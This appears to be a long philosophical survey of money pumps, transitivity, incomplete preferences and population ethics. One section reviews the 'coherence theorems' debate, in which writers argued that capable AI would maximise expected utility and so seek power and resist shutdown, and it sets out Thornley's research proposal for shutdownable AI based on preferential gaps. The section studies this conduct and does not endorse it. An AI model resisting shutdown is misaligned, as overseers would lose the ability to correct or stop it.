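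Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity*, shows that fixed values aren't enough. He imagines three people who must all have the same snack, with these benefits:

| | Apples | Bananas | Cherries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Betty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chico | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 7 | 3 |

If we add up the benefits, apples are best and cherries worst. Suppose instead that one snack is better than another when it is better for most people. Then apples are better than bananas, bananas are better than cherries, and cherries are better than apples. The benefits to each person haven't changed, so the circle comes from the rule for combining them, much as it did for the committed democrat. Huemer's argument therefore also depends on the assumption that the value of an outcome amounts to a single number, or something that behaves like one. He could say that this is what "degree" means, but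 a believer in circles will then deny that overall goodness comes in degrees.

Muñoz admits that majority rule is a poor way to combine values, because it ignores how large the benefits are. He proposes a more plausible rule for a spectrum of populations, and it can be adapted to pain. Each of the 26 lives has two scores, one for duration and one for intensity, with intensity falling from 26 in A to 1 in Z. If two lives differ by fewer than 20 points of intensity, the one with the longer pain is worse. If they differ by 20 or more, the one with the more intense pain is worse. Every life is then worse than the one before, and A is worse than Z, even though each life keeps the same scores in every comparison.

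Handfield points out that Temkin never identifies three lives in the spectrum that violate transitivity, though there must be some if we can rank every pair. Under the rule above, A, T and U are three such lives. A, a year of agony, is better than T, which has 524,288 years of a much milder pain. T is better than U, which has twice as many years of a pain one point milder still. But U is better than A. Reducing the milder pain by one point while doubling its length therefore reverses how it compares with the agony. Anyone who believes in such circles has to accept a reversal like this, which is hard to believe of any particular three lives, even for someone who accepts each general judgement behind the spectrum.

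Huemer also argues from dominance. He divides the lives into two collections of thirteen, the first containing A, C, E and so on to Y, and the second containing B, D, F and so on to Z. If we pair A with B, C with D, and so on to Y with Z, the life from the second collection is worse in every pair, so that collection seems worse overall. If we instead pair B with C, D with E, and so on to X with Y, and pair Z with A, the life from the first collection is worse in every pair. Each collection would have to be worse than the other, which is impossible.

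A defender of circles can deny that we may compare collections by pairing off their members. If a pain's badness depends on what we compare it with, we have no reason to favor one way of pairing the lives over another. But it is strange to think that replacing every part of a collection with something worse might not make the whole worse. For questions about value, the pairing argument has an advantage over the money pump because it requires no assumptions about what people should prefer or how they should trade.

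### Mixing pleasure with pain

Nebel tries to show that anyone who thinks outcomes can be better than one another in a circle has to give up more than transitivity. In his clearest example, the lives contain both pleasure and pain. Each step halves the years of pleasure while making the pleasure slightly stronger, and doubles the years of pain while making the pain slightly milder.

| Life | Years of pleasure | Years of pain |
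|---|---|---|
| Mix 1 | 100,663,296 (mild) | 1 (agony) |
| Mix 2 | 50,331,648 (slightly stronger) | 2 (slightly milder) |
| ... | Halving each time | Doubling each time |
| Mix 26 | 3 (ecstasy) | 33,554,432 (mild) |

Each mix is worse than the one before it, by the reasoning behind the original spectrum, because it has half the pleasure and twice the pain with only slight changes in intensity. But to someone who thinks no amount of hangnail pain is as bad as torture, Mix 1 will seem a bad life and Mix 26 a good one, so they will find Mix 26 better than Mix 1.

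Nebel adds the principle that anything worse than something bad is bad. If Mix 1 is bad, then Mix 2 is bad, so Mix 3 is bad, and so on to Mix 26, which was supposed to be good. This reasoning doesn't depend on transitivity. It implies that if any outcome in a circle is bad, they all are. The same holds for good outcomes, by the matching principle that anything better than something good is good. Someone who believes in these circles must therefore reject the principles or conclude that nothing is good or bad.

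Temkin uses a series of heads to suggest a way to resist principles of this kind. The series starts with an evenly covered head, and each step adds a lot of hair but makes the coverage slightly less even. Each head seems hairier than the one before, but the final head has a bald spot six inches across. Temkin suggests that a head might therefore be hairier than a hairy head and still be bald. Nebel replies that whatever makes one head hairier than another should also count towards whether it is hairy, so the extra hair can't matter to the comparison without also mattering to whether the head is bald.

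He also argues that if we ought to want what is good and prefer what is better, then without the principle about goodness a person might have to want x, prefer y to x, and not want y. Nebel thinks this combination is probably impossible, and certainly irrational. Even without either principle, he says, the claim that each mix is bad if the one before it is bad seems just as obvious as the claim that each mix is worse than the one before it.

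This is a good reason to think that at least one comparison in the spectrum is wrong, but it doesn't show which one. Nebel tentatively suggests that the mistake comes from vagueness, as in the *sorites* paradox, where one extra dollar never seems to make a poor person rich, yet enough dollars do. The mixed lives fit this pattern well, because a small change never seems enough to make a bad life stop being bad. Kraut thinks Temkin successfully defends the original spectrum against the charge that it is just another sorites. Small steps alone can't discredit a comparison, so we would need a further reason to reject the judgement that a much longer, slightly milder pain is worse. Nebel's argument provides one if his principles are true.

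Handfield suggests instead that in some pairs of neighbouring lives, neither life is better and the two aren't equally good. He imagines someone who won't exchange a long bout of flu for a longer migraine, or the migraine for the flu, even with a small bonus. At least two pairs in the spectrum must be unranked in this way. If only one were, the other comparisons would form an unbroken chain around the circle from one of its lives to the other, and transitivity would rank them.

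Nebel doubts that this works for the mixed lives. He thinks that if one of two comparable lives is bad and the other isn't, the bad one must be worse. Suppose Mix 1 is bad. If Mix 2 weren't bad, it would be better than Mix 1, which Handfield's proposal doesn't allow. So Mix 2 is bad too, and so on to Mix 26. Handfield could say that some neighbouring lives can't be compared at all, but Nebel finds this implausible for lives so alike.

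### When a comparison depends on the alternatives

Temkin explains how a circle could arise with what he calls the *Essentially Comparative View*. On this view, the factors that matter when we compare two outcomes, or how much they matter, can depend on which outcomes we are comparing. For example, duration is decisive when we compare two similar pains but hardly matters when we compare torture with a hangnail.

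Kraut illustrates the idea with a league of three baseball teams. Team A always beats B because of its pitching, B always beats C because of its batting, and C always beats A because of its strategy. We might call A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, taking everything relevant into account each time. Irene Bosco distinguishes two ways to understand such a case. Either "better than" is a single relation that isn't transitive, or each comparison involves a different relation, so transitivity doesn't apply. The second reading avoids a counterexample to transitivity, but it doesn't help someone who has to award one prize.

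On Temkin's version of the view, a money pump is still possible. The standard changes from one pair to another but stays the same for any given pair, so the woman always judges A better than B and Z better than A. If she prefers what she judges better, her pairwise preferences are as stable as the professor's, and that is enough for someone to exploit her.

The answer is less clear if how two outcomes compare depends on which other options are available. Johann Frick defended context-dependent betterness in a 2022 chapter on the mere addition paradox, a puzzle about whether adding people with worthwhile lives can make the world better. Gustafsson lists the chapter among works that overlooked the money pumps that foresight can't stop. Someone with such a view could have an orderly ranking, with no circle, in every situation, so it might seem that no one could exploit them.

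But the Upfront Money Pump can work without a fixed circle of preferences, as long as losing an option turns the professor against his favourite. Suppose he ranks contract A above B and C when all three are available, but prefers C to A when he can have only one of those two. The dean asks for $20 to let him keep A. If he refuses, the dean will offer B and then C. If "available" means still within reach, only A and C remain at the last offer, and the professor would take C. Refusing to pay will therefore get him B or C, depending on what he does when the dean offers B. At the start, all three are still within reach and he ranks A minus $20 above both B and C, so he pays.

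He can avoid the loss if "available" means available at the start. Then he still ranks A above C at the last offer, because B was available earlier, and he keeps A without paying. Unlike the resolute professor of the previous section, he never acts against his preferences, but he too must reject decision-tree separability, since options he can no longer reach affect what he ought to choose. A mother who has tossed a coin between her children can explain that the past matters to her because she cares about fairness. It is harder to see why a pain should become better or worse because a different pain is no longer an option.

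Nebel tests a related idea, that betterness depends on a reference point, such as how things actually are. In an example he takes from Robert Adams, Helen Keller might have had a happier life if she had never become deafblind, but that life would have had very little of what she cared about in her actual one. Relative to her actual life, the other life may not have been better for her. Perhaps the circle in a spectrum argument comes from moving the reference point at each step. Nebel replies that we can keep it fixed by supposing that we are deciding whether to create a person who would have one of the mixed lives. From this neutral position, each mix still seems worse than the one before, and Mix 26 still seems better than Mix 1, so the circle seems to remain even when the reference point doesn't change.

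### Do ordinary duties run in circles?

All these examples are about which outcome is better. *Deontic Cycling and the Structure of Commonsense Morality* (Willenken 2012) claims that almost any recognisable version of common-sense morality implies a similar circle in reasons for action. For some actions A, B and C, a person would have stronger reason to do B than A, C than B, and A than C. If so, we have to give up either common-sense morality or the belief that reasons can't run in a circle.

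Frances Kamm gives a case of this general kind, which Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, examines. You are on your way to a café, where you have promised to meet a friend, when you pass a crumbling building with someone inside. You could save the person's life, but only by letting the rubble crush both your arms. Taking your options two at a time, common sense seems to say this:

- You may do nothing instead of saving the person, because the sacrifice is too great to require.
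- You may save the person instead of keeping your promise, because a life matters more than meeting a friend.
- You may not do nothing instead of keeping your promise.

So being permitted to choose one action over another isn't transitive. Muñoz doesn't think this makes common sense incoherent. On his account, what we may do depends on reasons and also on *prerogatives*, which can make an action permissible without giving us any reason to do it. Your prerogative not to give up your arms lets you refuse the rescue despite the strong reasons for it, but gives you no excuse for sitting on the pavement when you could easily keep your promise.

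These permissions do not yet form a circle of the kind Willenken describes. For that, you would need stronger reason to save the person than to keep your promise, stronger reason to keep your promise than to do nothing, and stronger reason to do nothing than to save the person. The last claim is plausible only if we count the loss of your arms. But then we should count it in the first claim too, which makes it doubtful that you have stronger reason to save the person than to keep your promise. You are only permitted to save them. In this case, at least, we get a circle only if we count the loss of your arms in one comparison and ignore it in another.

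Critics have said something similar about Willenken's argument as a whole. A reply in the same journal, *Action Individuation and Deontic Cycling* (2012), argues that the apparent circles come from an idiosyncratic way of distinguishing one action from another and disappear with more traditional methods. Simkulet (2014), in *The Deontic Cycling Problem*, blames incomplete descriptions of the cases. "Doing nothing", for instance, might mean letting someone die or letting down a friend, depending on what else you could have done. This sort of answer has a limit, though, because if every change in the alternatives created a new action, no three actions could violate transitivity, and the principle could not guide our choices.

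Kamm's case looks more like a preferential gap than a circle. Keeping the promise is better than doing nothing, but neither is clearly better or worse than the rescue. Similarly, adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg may not settle the choice between it and the wedding album. Someone can follow all three verdicts without having circular preferences.

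## Must a coherent agent be able to rank every pair of options?

Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Money pumps give weaker support to this axiom than to the ban on cyclic preferences, because a person with preferential gaps can avoid paying for nothing without acting against any preference. A separate argument from dominance is a stronger challenge to anyone who thinks some lives or outcomes can't be compared, although they can avoid it by rejecting an attractive principle about lotteries.

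### Having to choose

Completeness is often defended on the grounds that we always choose in the end, but choosing an option doesn't prove that we rank it at least as high as the alternative. Someone who must take either a Fabergé egg or a wedding album will leave with one of them, but they may have picked it without ranking the two. If adding a dollar to the egg doesn't settle the matter, they weren't indifferent either, because an indifferent person would then prefer the egg.

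This test relies on an assumption about transitivity. The coffee drinker who can't taste one extra lump of sugar is also unmoved by small changes, but has no gaps in their preferences. They are indifferent between each cup and the next, though not between the first and the last. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness, and conclude that the arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice. Someone with a preference gap between the egg and the album can take either, since they don't prefer the other.

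Completeness is less demanding than it sounds, because it doesn't require a person to have ranked all possible options in advance. Gustafsson compares a person with complete preferences to a calculator, which doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers but can work out any sum when needed. This explains how someone can have complete preferences over options they have never compared, but it doesn't resolve the case of the egg and the album, which the person has compared at length without reaching a ranking.

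Many theorists have found the completeness axiom hard to believe. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who wrote in 1962 that it was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. Aumann thought several of the axioms were inaccurate descriptions of real life, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

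The doubt matters most in ethics. Suppose you can save only one of your parents, and you don't judge either rescue better than the other. You then learn that saving your father comes with free grief counselling for the loss of your mother. If the two rescues had been exactly equal in value, you would now be required to save your father, which few people would accept. Philosophers have made similar claims about comparing life as an artist with life as a banker, greater total welfare with greater equality, and benefits to different people. If rational preferences must be complete, people who hold such views and prefer only what they judge to be better are irrational.

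### A pump that permits the loss

Suppose a collector owns an egg. She has no preference between the egg and an album, but she does not consider them equally good. The same is true of the album and the egg minus a dollar. A dealer offers her the album in exchange for the egg. If she accepts, he will offer to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar.

She may accept the first swap because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album, and the second because she doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar. If she accepts both, she ends up with the egg she started with and one dollar less, even though she knew both offers from the start. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this scheme in 1997, and Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump.

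Her preferences permit her to refuse either swap at no loss, so this is not a forcing pump. The dealer might even trade the album for only the egg, which he may not want. In the Upfront Money Pump, by contrast, the professor had to pay.

Gustafsson argues that the collector should nevertheless refuse the first swap. His argument goes like this:

1. It would be irrational to make both swaps, because she would knowingly pay for what she could have kept for free.
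2. If a series of choices is irrational and the person's preferences and beliefs are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. The second swap isn't irrational. By then she can have only the album or the egg minus a dollar, and she prefers neither.
4. So if she made both swaps, the irrational choice would be the first.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person will in fact do later.
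6. So the first swap is irrational even if she would go on to keep the album.

He also defends a more general rule of caution, which forbids choosing an option that might lead, through later choices that aren't irrational, to something worse than an alternative could lead to, unless the alternative carries the same kind of risk. Refusing the first swap guarantees her the egg, while accepting it might leave her with the egg and a dollar less, and can't get her anything she prefers to the egg. If she follows this rule, she keeps the egg and the dealer makes no money from her.

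### A pump against the cautious

Gustafsson then exploits this caution in what he calls the Precaution Money Pump. The collector starts with the egg. The dealer makes her up to four offers and stops as soon as she accepts one.

| The dealer offers | If the collector accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| To leave her alone for $1 | Egg minus $1 | Second offer |
| To leave her alone for $2 | Egg minus $2 | Third offer |
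| The album for the egg | Album | Fourth offer |
| The album for the egg and $1 | Album minus $1 | Egg |

She could keep the egg for nothing by refusing all four offers. Assume that her gap between the egg and the album survives a fee of $2 on the egg or $1 on the album. She reasons backwards:

1. At the fourth offer she would choose between the album minus $1 and the egg. She prefers neither, so she might take either.
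2. At the third offer, refusing might therefore leave her with the album minus $1, which is worse than the album. It can't lead to anything she prefers to the album. So caution requires her to take the album.
3. At the second offer she would really be choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album. She has a gap here too, so she might take either.
4. At the first offer, refusing might therefore leave her with the egg minus $2, which is worse than the egg minus $1. It can't lead to anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. So caution requires her to pay the dollar.

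Gustafsson can make this argument with the same limited assumption about self-trust as in the Upfront Money Pump. If small changes in money don't alter the agent's preferences, he can also add earlier rounds that make her pay a large sum.

This pump needs several assumptions that the pump against cyclic preferences did not. One is that gaps are symmetrical, so that if a small fee on the egg leaves the gap open, some small fee on the album does too. Gustafsson finds this plausible because perplexity about how the two compare should work in both directions. The most doubtful assumption is the collector's caution. She can refuse every offer and keep the egg, or take the album at the third offer, without ever acting against a preference. She pays the dollar only to guard against her own later choices, which she fully controls.

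Suppose she always settles such choices by keeping what she has, and knows it. She is then certain that she would refuse the second offer, so paying a dollar to protect herself from accepting it seems silly. Gustafsson replies that his argument makes no assumptions about what she expects to do, so it applies even if she is certain. He thinks the objection would succeed only if it were irrational for her to break her habit when the second offer came, and decision-tree separability rules that out.

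But her certainty seems relevant to the premise that making both swaps in the Single-Souring Money Pump is irrational. Suppose she accepts the album, certain that she will keep it, and then pays a dollar to get the egg back. She knew what the dealer would offer, but not that she would accept it. We could say that she was wrong about herself without saying that it was irrational to take the album.

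### Never settling for less than what one turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses the egg and the album to explain preferential gaps. He proposes that people with such gaps never choose an option they like less than one they turned down earlier. Someone who follows this policy and gives up the egg for the album won't then trade the album for the egg minus a dollar, so the Single-Souring Money Pump fails.

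The policy also stops the Precaution Money Pump. If the collector refuses to pay $1, she won't later pay $2 for the same result. If she refuses the album at the third offer, she won't take the album minus $1 at the fourth. So if she refuses the first offer, she can end up only with the egg or the album. She prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, and doesn't think the album is worse than the egg minus a dollar. Once she can count on herself to follow the policy, refusing the first offer is the cautious choice.

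Thornley proves that the policy never requires her to act against a preference. He assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows what offers are coming, and that she can reason backwards. In the simplest case, she has turned down X and now faces a choice between Y and Z:

1. She foresaw this choice. If she had preferred X to both Y and Z, she would have taken X. So there is at least one of them to which she doesn't prefer X.
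2. Suppose the policy now makes her act against a preference. Then it forbids the option she prefers, say Y, and leaves her with Z.
3. It forbids Y only if she prefers X to Y. She also prefers Y to Z, so by transitivity she prefers X to Z.
4. She then prefers X to both Y and Z, which contradicts step 1.

The professor could save his $20 only by turning down something he preferred, but the collector gives up nothing she prefers.

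Gustafsson objects that the policy lets past options affect present choices, which is also his objection to resolute choice. When the dealer offers the egg back for a dollar, the agent can no longer have it for free, and Gustafsson regards the fact that she once could as a sunk cost.

The comparison with sunk costs seems weak. People who honour sunk costs usually go wrong by giving up something they now prefer, such as an evening at home, because they have already paid for a theatre ticket. The collector has no such preference to give up. She can even agree with Gustafsson that it would be rational to take the egg minus a dollar, and use her memory only to choose between two things she may rationally take. But she has to reject his claim that she must guard against any later choice that would be permissible, even when she knows she won't make it.

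### Does the policy fill in the gaps?

Under Thornley's policy, once the collector has exchanged the egg for the album, she will always keep the album rather than take the egg minus a dollar, just as she would if she preferred the album. If every such choice removes another gap in her preferences, she may eventually behave as if they were complete. Thornley accepts that this could happen after she has turned down a wide enough range of options, but thinks it might take a very long time or never happen.

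Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes a rule much like Thornley's. From the plans that are acceptable now, the agent may choose any that was not worse than another of these plans at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent who follows this rule never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. This holds both for agents who naively pick a new plan at each step and for those who reason backwards. When outcomes are uncertain, the result for naive agents, but not for those who reason backwards, requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

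Petersen also shows that backward reasoning alone does not protect the agent. The agent can still end up with something worse than it could have had unless it breaks ties using the part of the rule that refers to earlier options.

Petersen addresses whether the gaps disappear with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, as if it preferred hay. But it could just as well have set off towards the water, and its later steps only carry out the plan it picked. The same is true of the collector, as long as she foresaw the possible offers and chose a plan that covered all of them.

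The argument is harder to apply when an agent meets options it never thought of, because it can't have planned for them. For these cases, Petersen proves limits on how far the agent can come to act as if its preferences were complete. Gaps in its preferences are filled in only when new options appear, and some gaps always remain because the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how far this can go.

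### The "coherence theorems" dispute

AI safety researchers have long debated whether capable agents must have complete preferences. In 2007 Stephen Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility theory from the requirement that a system avoid vulnerabilities, meaning ways of losing resources without benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote that a family of theorems supports the same conclusion. He argued that an agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility must be following a *dominated strategy*, one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none.

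Writers concluded from this that sufficiently advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility, since they wouldn't follow dominated strategies. They often added that such systems would probably seek power and resources and resist shutdown. The theorems thus became part of the case that advanced AI is dangerous.

In 2023 Thornley went through the theorems that people cited and argued that none of them supports the first step.

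| Theorem | What it concerns | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker-Jeffrey | Which preferences fit the expected utility formula | Doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book theorems, Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief | Puts no constraint on preferences |
| Complete Class Theorem | Policies for acting on observations | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

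The Complete Class Theorem comes closest. It concerns policies that tell an agent what to do after each possible observation. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive chance. But the theorem applies only if the agent can rank the results in every circumstance, so it can't show that an agent must be able to. Thornley finds a similar gap in Omohundro's argument, because Omohundro overlooks completeness and so treats the absence of cycles as if it were transitivity.

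Some critics replied that the Complete Class Theorem is about behaviour. An agent might have gaps in its preferences and remember what it turned down, but an observer could still describe it as giving equal value to whatever it first had trouble choosing between. We can usually find a utility function that fits what the collector did with one dealer. But the reply works only if we ignore the choices she could have made, because no single function fits everything she is willing to do. She might take the album over the egg plus a dollar, and she might take the egg over the album. To maximise one function in both cases, she would have to value the album at least as much as the egg plus a dollar, and the egg at least as much as the album, although she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

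Another critic offered a short theorem to show that coherence theorems do exist. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for moving from any possible world to any other. If no circle of moves can extract money from it, its willingness to pay can't be cyclic. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. The theorem also assumes completeness, as the critic had acknowledged, because the agent has a price for every move. By the end they agreed on most of the substance and were arguing about whether earlier writers had made a serious error or only left an assumption unstated.

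John Wentworth and David Lorell made the stronger claim in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. Wentworth now says he was wrong about an example he had given four years earlier, of an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom. The agent never trades one for the other, so no utility function over toppings describes it, yet it didn't seem to be making any mistake.

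Thornley answers that they considered only agents that refuse any trade for something they can't compare with what they have. Such an agent does miss out. If it held the egg and could trade it for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, it would refuse the first trade and never get the dollar. But its rule for choosing is to blame. An agent that looks ahead and remembers what it has turned down would end up with the album or with the egg plus a dollar, and it doesn't prefer the egg to either.

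Thornley cares about this question because he hopes to build AI systems that let people shut them down. He proposes giving them preferential gaps between being shut down sooner and later. A system with complete preferences would neither resist nor seek shutdown only if it valued the two exactly equally, and the slightest change could upset that balance, whereas a gap would survive small changes. If incomplete preferences led to dominated strategies, a capable system would have a reason to complete its preferences. Thornley's policy and Petersen's proofs remove that reason, but they don't show that training will produce systems with gaps or preserve those gaps.

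### Lotteries over lives that can't be compared

The case against incomparability doesn't have to involve a dealer. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, argue from two principles about lotteries. Suppose that the life of an artist and the life of a banker are incomparable, and remain so if we improve the artist's life slightly. A fair coin will decide how the lives of Ann and Bob go, and we can choose between two lotteries:

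| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann is an artist, Bob a banker | Ann is a banker, Bob an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both are slightly better-off artists | Both are bankers |

Lottery 2 looks better for both Ann and Bob. Lottery 1 gives Ann an even chance of being an artist or a banker, while Lottery 2 gives her an even chance of being a slightly better-off artist or a banker. The same is true of Bob. So Lottery 2 seems better overall, by a weak form of the principle that an option is better if it is better in expectation for some people and worse for no one. Tarsney and colleagues call their version Personal Good.

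But no outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any outcome of Lottery 1. Compare two improved artists with one artist and one banker. At least one person has exchanged a banker's life for an artist's, and if those lives are incomparable, it is hard to see how the outcome as a whole could be better or worse. The same goes for two bankers. According to a principle called *Negative Dominance*, one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's, so Lottery 2 isn't better after all.

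We therefore have to give up Personal Good, Negative Dominance or the claim that the two lives are incomparable. The argument also assumes that incomparability between lives carries over to outcomes that contain them and survives a small improvement. Both assumptions are close to what people mean by incomparability. It can also be adapted to groups, to trade-offs between welfare and equality, and, by replacing the banker's life with nonexistence, to views about creating people.

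Negative Dominance is weaker than a principle that some defenders of incomparability accept. Suppose a coin toss decided which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and a dollar is then added to the left-hand box. However the coin landed, the collector doesn't prefer what is in the left-hand box, because adding a dollar to either item doesn't make her prefer it to the other. The stronger principle implies that she therefore shouldn't prefer that box. But the left-hand box gives her an even chance of the egg plus a dollar or the album plus a dollar, while the other box gives her an even chance of the egg or the album. Most decision theorists would say that she should take the box with the dollar. Negative Dominance allows this, since the album plus a dollar is better than the album alone.

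Lederman shows that Negative Dominance raises a problem even for one person choosing for themselves. Suppose a shopper has a gap between what they have now and a trade that gains four apples and loses two oranges, and another gap between what they have now and a trade that gains four oranges and loses two apples. A coin toss between the two trades gains them one apple and one orange on average, which they would gladly accept if it were certain. That may seem to be a reason to prefer the coin toss to what they have, but Negative Dominance rules out this preference because they don't prefer either of the two results they could end up with. Lederman sides with Negative Dominance. He proves that, under plausible further conditions, it conflicts with the independence axiom, and he constructs a consistent theory that gives up independence and keeps the gaps.

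That theory shows that one can accept both gaps and Negative Dominance in choices for oneself, but it doesn't help with Ann and Bob, where the conflict is with Personal Good. Egalitarians may reject Personal Good because it ignores how equally people end up, and others may doubt that a mere chance of a better life is good for anyone. Tarsney and colleagues point out that neither complaint has much to do with incomparability, and they think rejecting Negative Dominance is the more natural response for a defender of incomparability.

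The defender can replace it with a similar principle, which considers every reasonable way of filling in the gaps to get a complete ranking. One lottery can be better than another only if, on each of these rankings, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Lottery 2 passes this test, though which of its outcomes is better depends on the ranking. If a ranking puts the artist's life at least as high as the banker's, then two improved artists are better than one artist and one banker. If it puts the banker's life higher, then two bankers are better.

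This answer is especially natural for people who think incomparability is a kind of vagueness, so that there is no fact about which complete ranking is correct. It is harder to accept for those who think that neither life is better and that the two are not equal. They might have said that nobody could be required to choose Lottery 2, because none of its possible outcomes is better than any possible outcome of Lottery 1. If they keep Personal Good, they have to accept that one lottery can be better than another even though none of its possible outcomes is.

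## Do money pumps refute the view that adding happy people is neutral?

Money pumps refute the view if "neutral" means that a world with an extra happy person is exactly as good as the same world without them. Anyone who believes this and wants people to be happier has cyclic preferences, and a trader can take money from them even if they look ahead. But "neutral" can also mean that we can't rank the two worlds, or that we may choose either, and money pumps don't refute these versions. The objections to them come from our judgements about harm, equality and the size of populations.

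### Making people happy and making happy people

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, thinks most people share this intuition and that public policy depends on it. For example, economists valuing safer roads count the years of life that survivors gain but leave out the wellbeing of the survivors' later descendants, which will add up to far more.

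Few people are neutral about every new life. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a button that would create a man who suffers for 60 years and is never happy. Pressing it would clearly be wrong. The *procreation asymmetry* combines this judgement with the view that we needn't create people who would be happy.

### Three worlds and 98 cents

Suppose a planner can choose between three worlds that differ only in what happens to Alice, who hasn't been born yet. In World 1 she never exists, in World 2 she is slightly happy, and in World 3 she is very happy. The planner thinks it makes no difference whether Alice exists, but that if she does, it is better for her to be happier. A trader offers three deals:

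1. The planner receives one cent to move from World 1 to World 2. She is neutral about creating Alice, so she takes the money.
2. She pays $1 to move from World 2 to World 3, because this makes Alice much happier.
3. She receives one cent to move from World 3 back to World 1. She is neutral about this too, so she accepts.

She is back in World 1 and has lost 98 cents.

The same thing can happen to someone who thinks that creating happy people is good, but only a tenth as good as giving existing people the same happiness. Suppose Alice's life in World 3 is worth 2 units, but only 0.2 when the alternative is that she never exists. This person will move to World 2 for nothing, give up 1 unit to reach World 3, and then accept 0.5 units to return to World 1, ending up half a unit worse off.

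A planner who looks ahead avoids this form of the pump. She can see that she would accept the last deal, so paying the dollar would take her back to World 1 with 98 cents less. She would rather stay in World 2 with her extra cent, so she makes only the first trade and loses nothing.

But her preferences form a circle, so the trader can use the Upfront Money Pump that caught the foresighted professor. Now each acceptance ends the dealing:

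| The trader offers | If the planner accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| To leave her in World 1 for 98 cents | World 1, 98 cents poorer | Second offer |
| World 3 for 99 cents | World 3, 99 cents poorer | Third offer |
| World 2 and a cent | World 2, one cent richer | World 1 for free |

At the third offer she would take World 2 and the cent. At the second, she would choose World 3 instead, since it costs her only a dollar more and makes Alice much happier. So if she refuses the first offer, she will end up in World 3 and 99 cents poorer. Accepting it gives her World 1 and saves her a cent. Since she doesn't mind whether Alice exists, she accepts, and pays 98 cents for World 1, which she could have kept for nothing. A similar series of offers leaves the person who counts a tenth of Alice's happiness worse off by half a unit.

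The pump works against any view on which Alice's happiness counts for little or nothing when we compare her existence with her absence, but counts in full when we compare two worlds that both contain her. Philosophers who defend neutrality mostly hold other views. Some count only people who are already alive, and others count only those who will exist whatever we do. Neither group would pay the dollar for World 3, since Alice isn't alive yet and might never be. Others try to minimise harm, and say that World 2 harms Alice if she could have had World 3. They refuse the opening trade if they know that World 3 will be on offer. Thornley, who proposed the policy for people with preferential gaps, criticises all these views. But in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, written as EJT (2024), he concedes that the best-known arguments mostly work only against particular versions.

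Some of these ways of avoiding the money pump have implications that are hard to accept. For example, someone who counts only people now alive must conclude that it doesn't matter whether we leave a habitable planet to those born in the next century.

### Neutrality as a gap

Broome has a simpler argument against treating neutrality as equal goodness. The numbers in Steele's *Neutrality and Longtermism* illustrate it. Two people are at welfare levels 2 and 3, and we could add nobody, add a third person at level 4, or add the same person at level 5. If each addition is exactly as good as adding nobody, then the two additions are equally good. But adding the third person at level 5 is better, because it is better for that person and no worse for anyone else.

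The contradiction disappears if there is a gap between adding someone and not adding them, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The planner then has no preference between World 1 and either of the others, even with a few cents added. Like the collector with her egg and album, she may make the losing trades but doesn't have to. She can avoid them by following Thornley's policy and refusing to return to World 1 with less money than she had when she left.

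Broome objects that neutrality of this kind is "greedy", meaning that it cancels out real harms and benefits. Measure how well people's lives go by the number of good years in them, and suppose that a life of anything from 40 to 80 good years is neutral to add:

| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 80 years | Never exists |
| Outcome 2 | 80 years | 40 years |
| Outcome 3 | 60 years | 70 years |

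Outcome 2 isn't worse than Outcome 1, because it only adds a life, which is supposed to be neutral. Outcome 3 is better than Outcome 2, because the woman gains more than the man loses, and the worse-off person now has 60 years rather than 40. So Outcome 3 can't be worse than Outcome 1. But it differs from Outcome 1 only in that the man loses 20 years, which is bad, and the woman exists, which is supposed to be neutral. A bad change and a neutral one should together make Outcome 3 worse than Outcome 1.

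The problem is much worse on a large scale. Broome expected global warming to kill tens of millions of people and to change how many are ever born, though he wouldn't guess in which direction. If population changes are neutral in this greedy way, a large enough change could cancel out all those deaths, and we couldn't say global warming was bad. He finds this absurd and concludes that at most one level of wellbeing is neutral.

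Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that the intuition is defensible if interpreted correctly. On his account, outcomes are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one, and he does not consider neutrality's greediness unacceptable. Qizilbash, in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, also defends the idea that adding someone can be "on a par" with not adding them.

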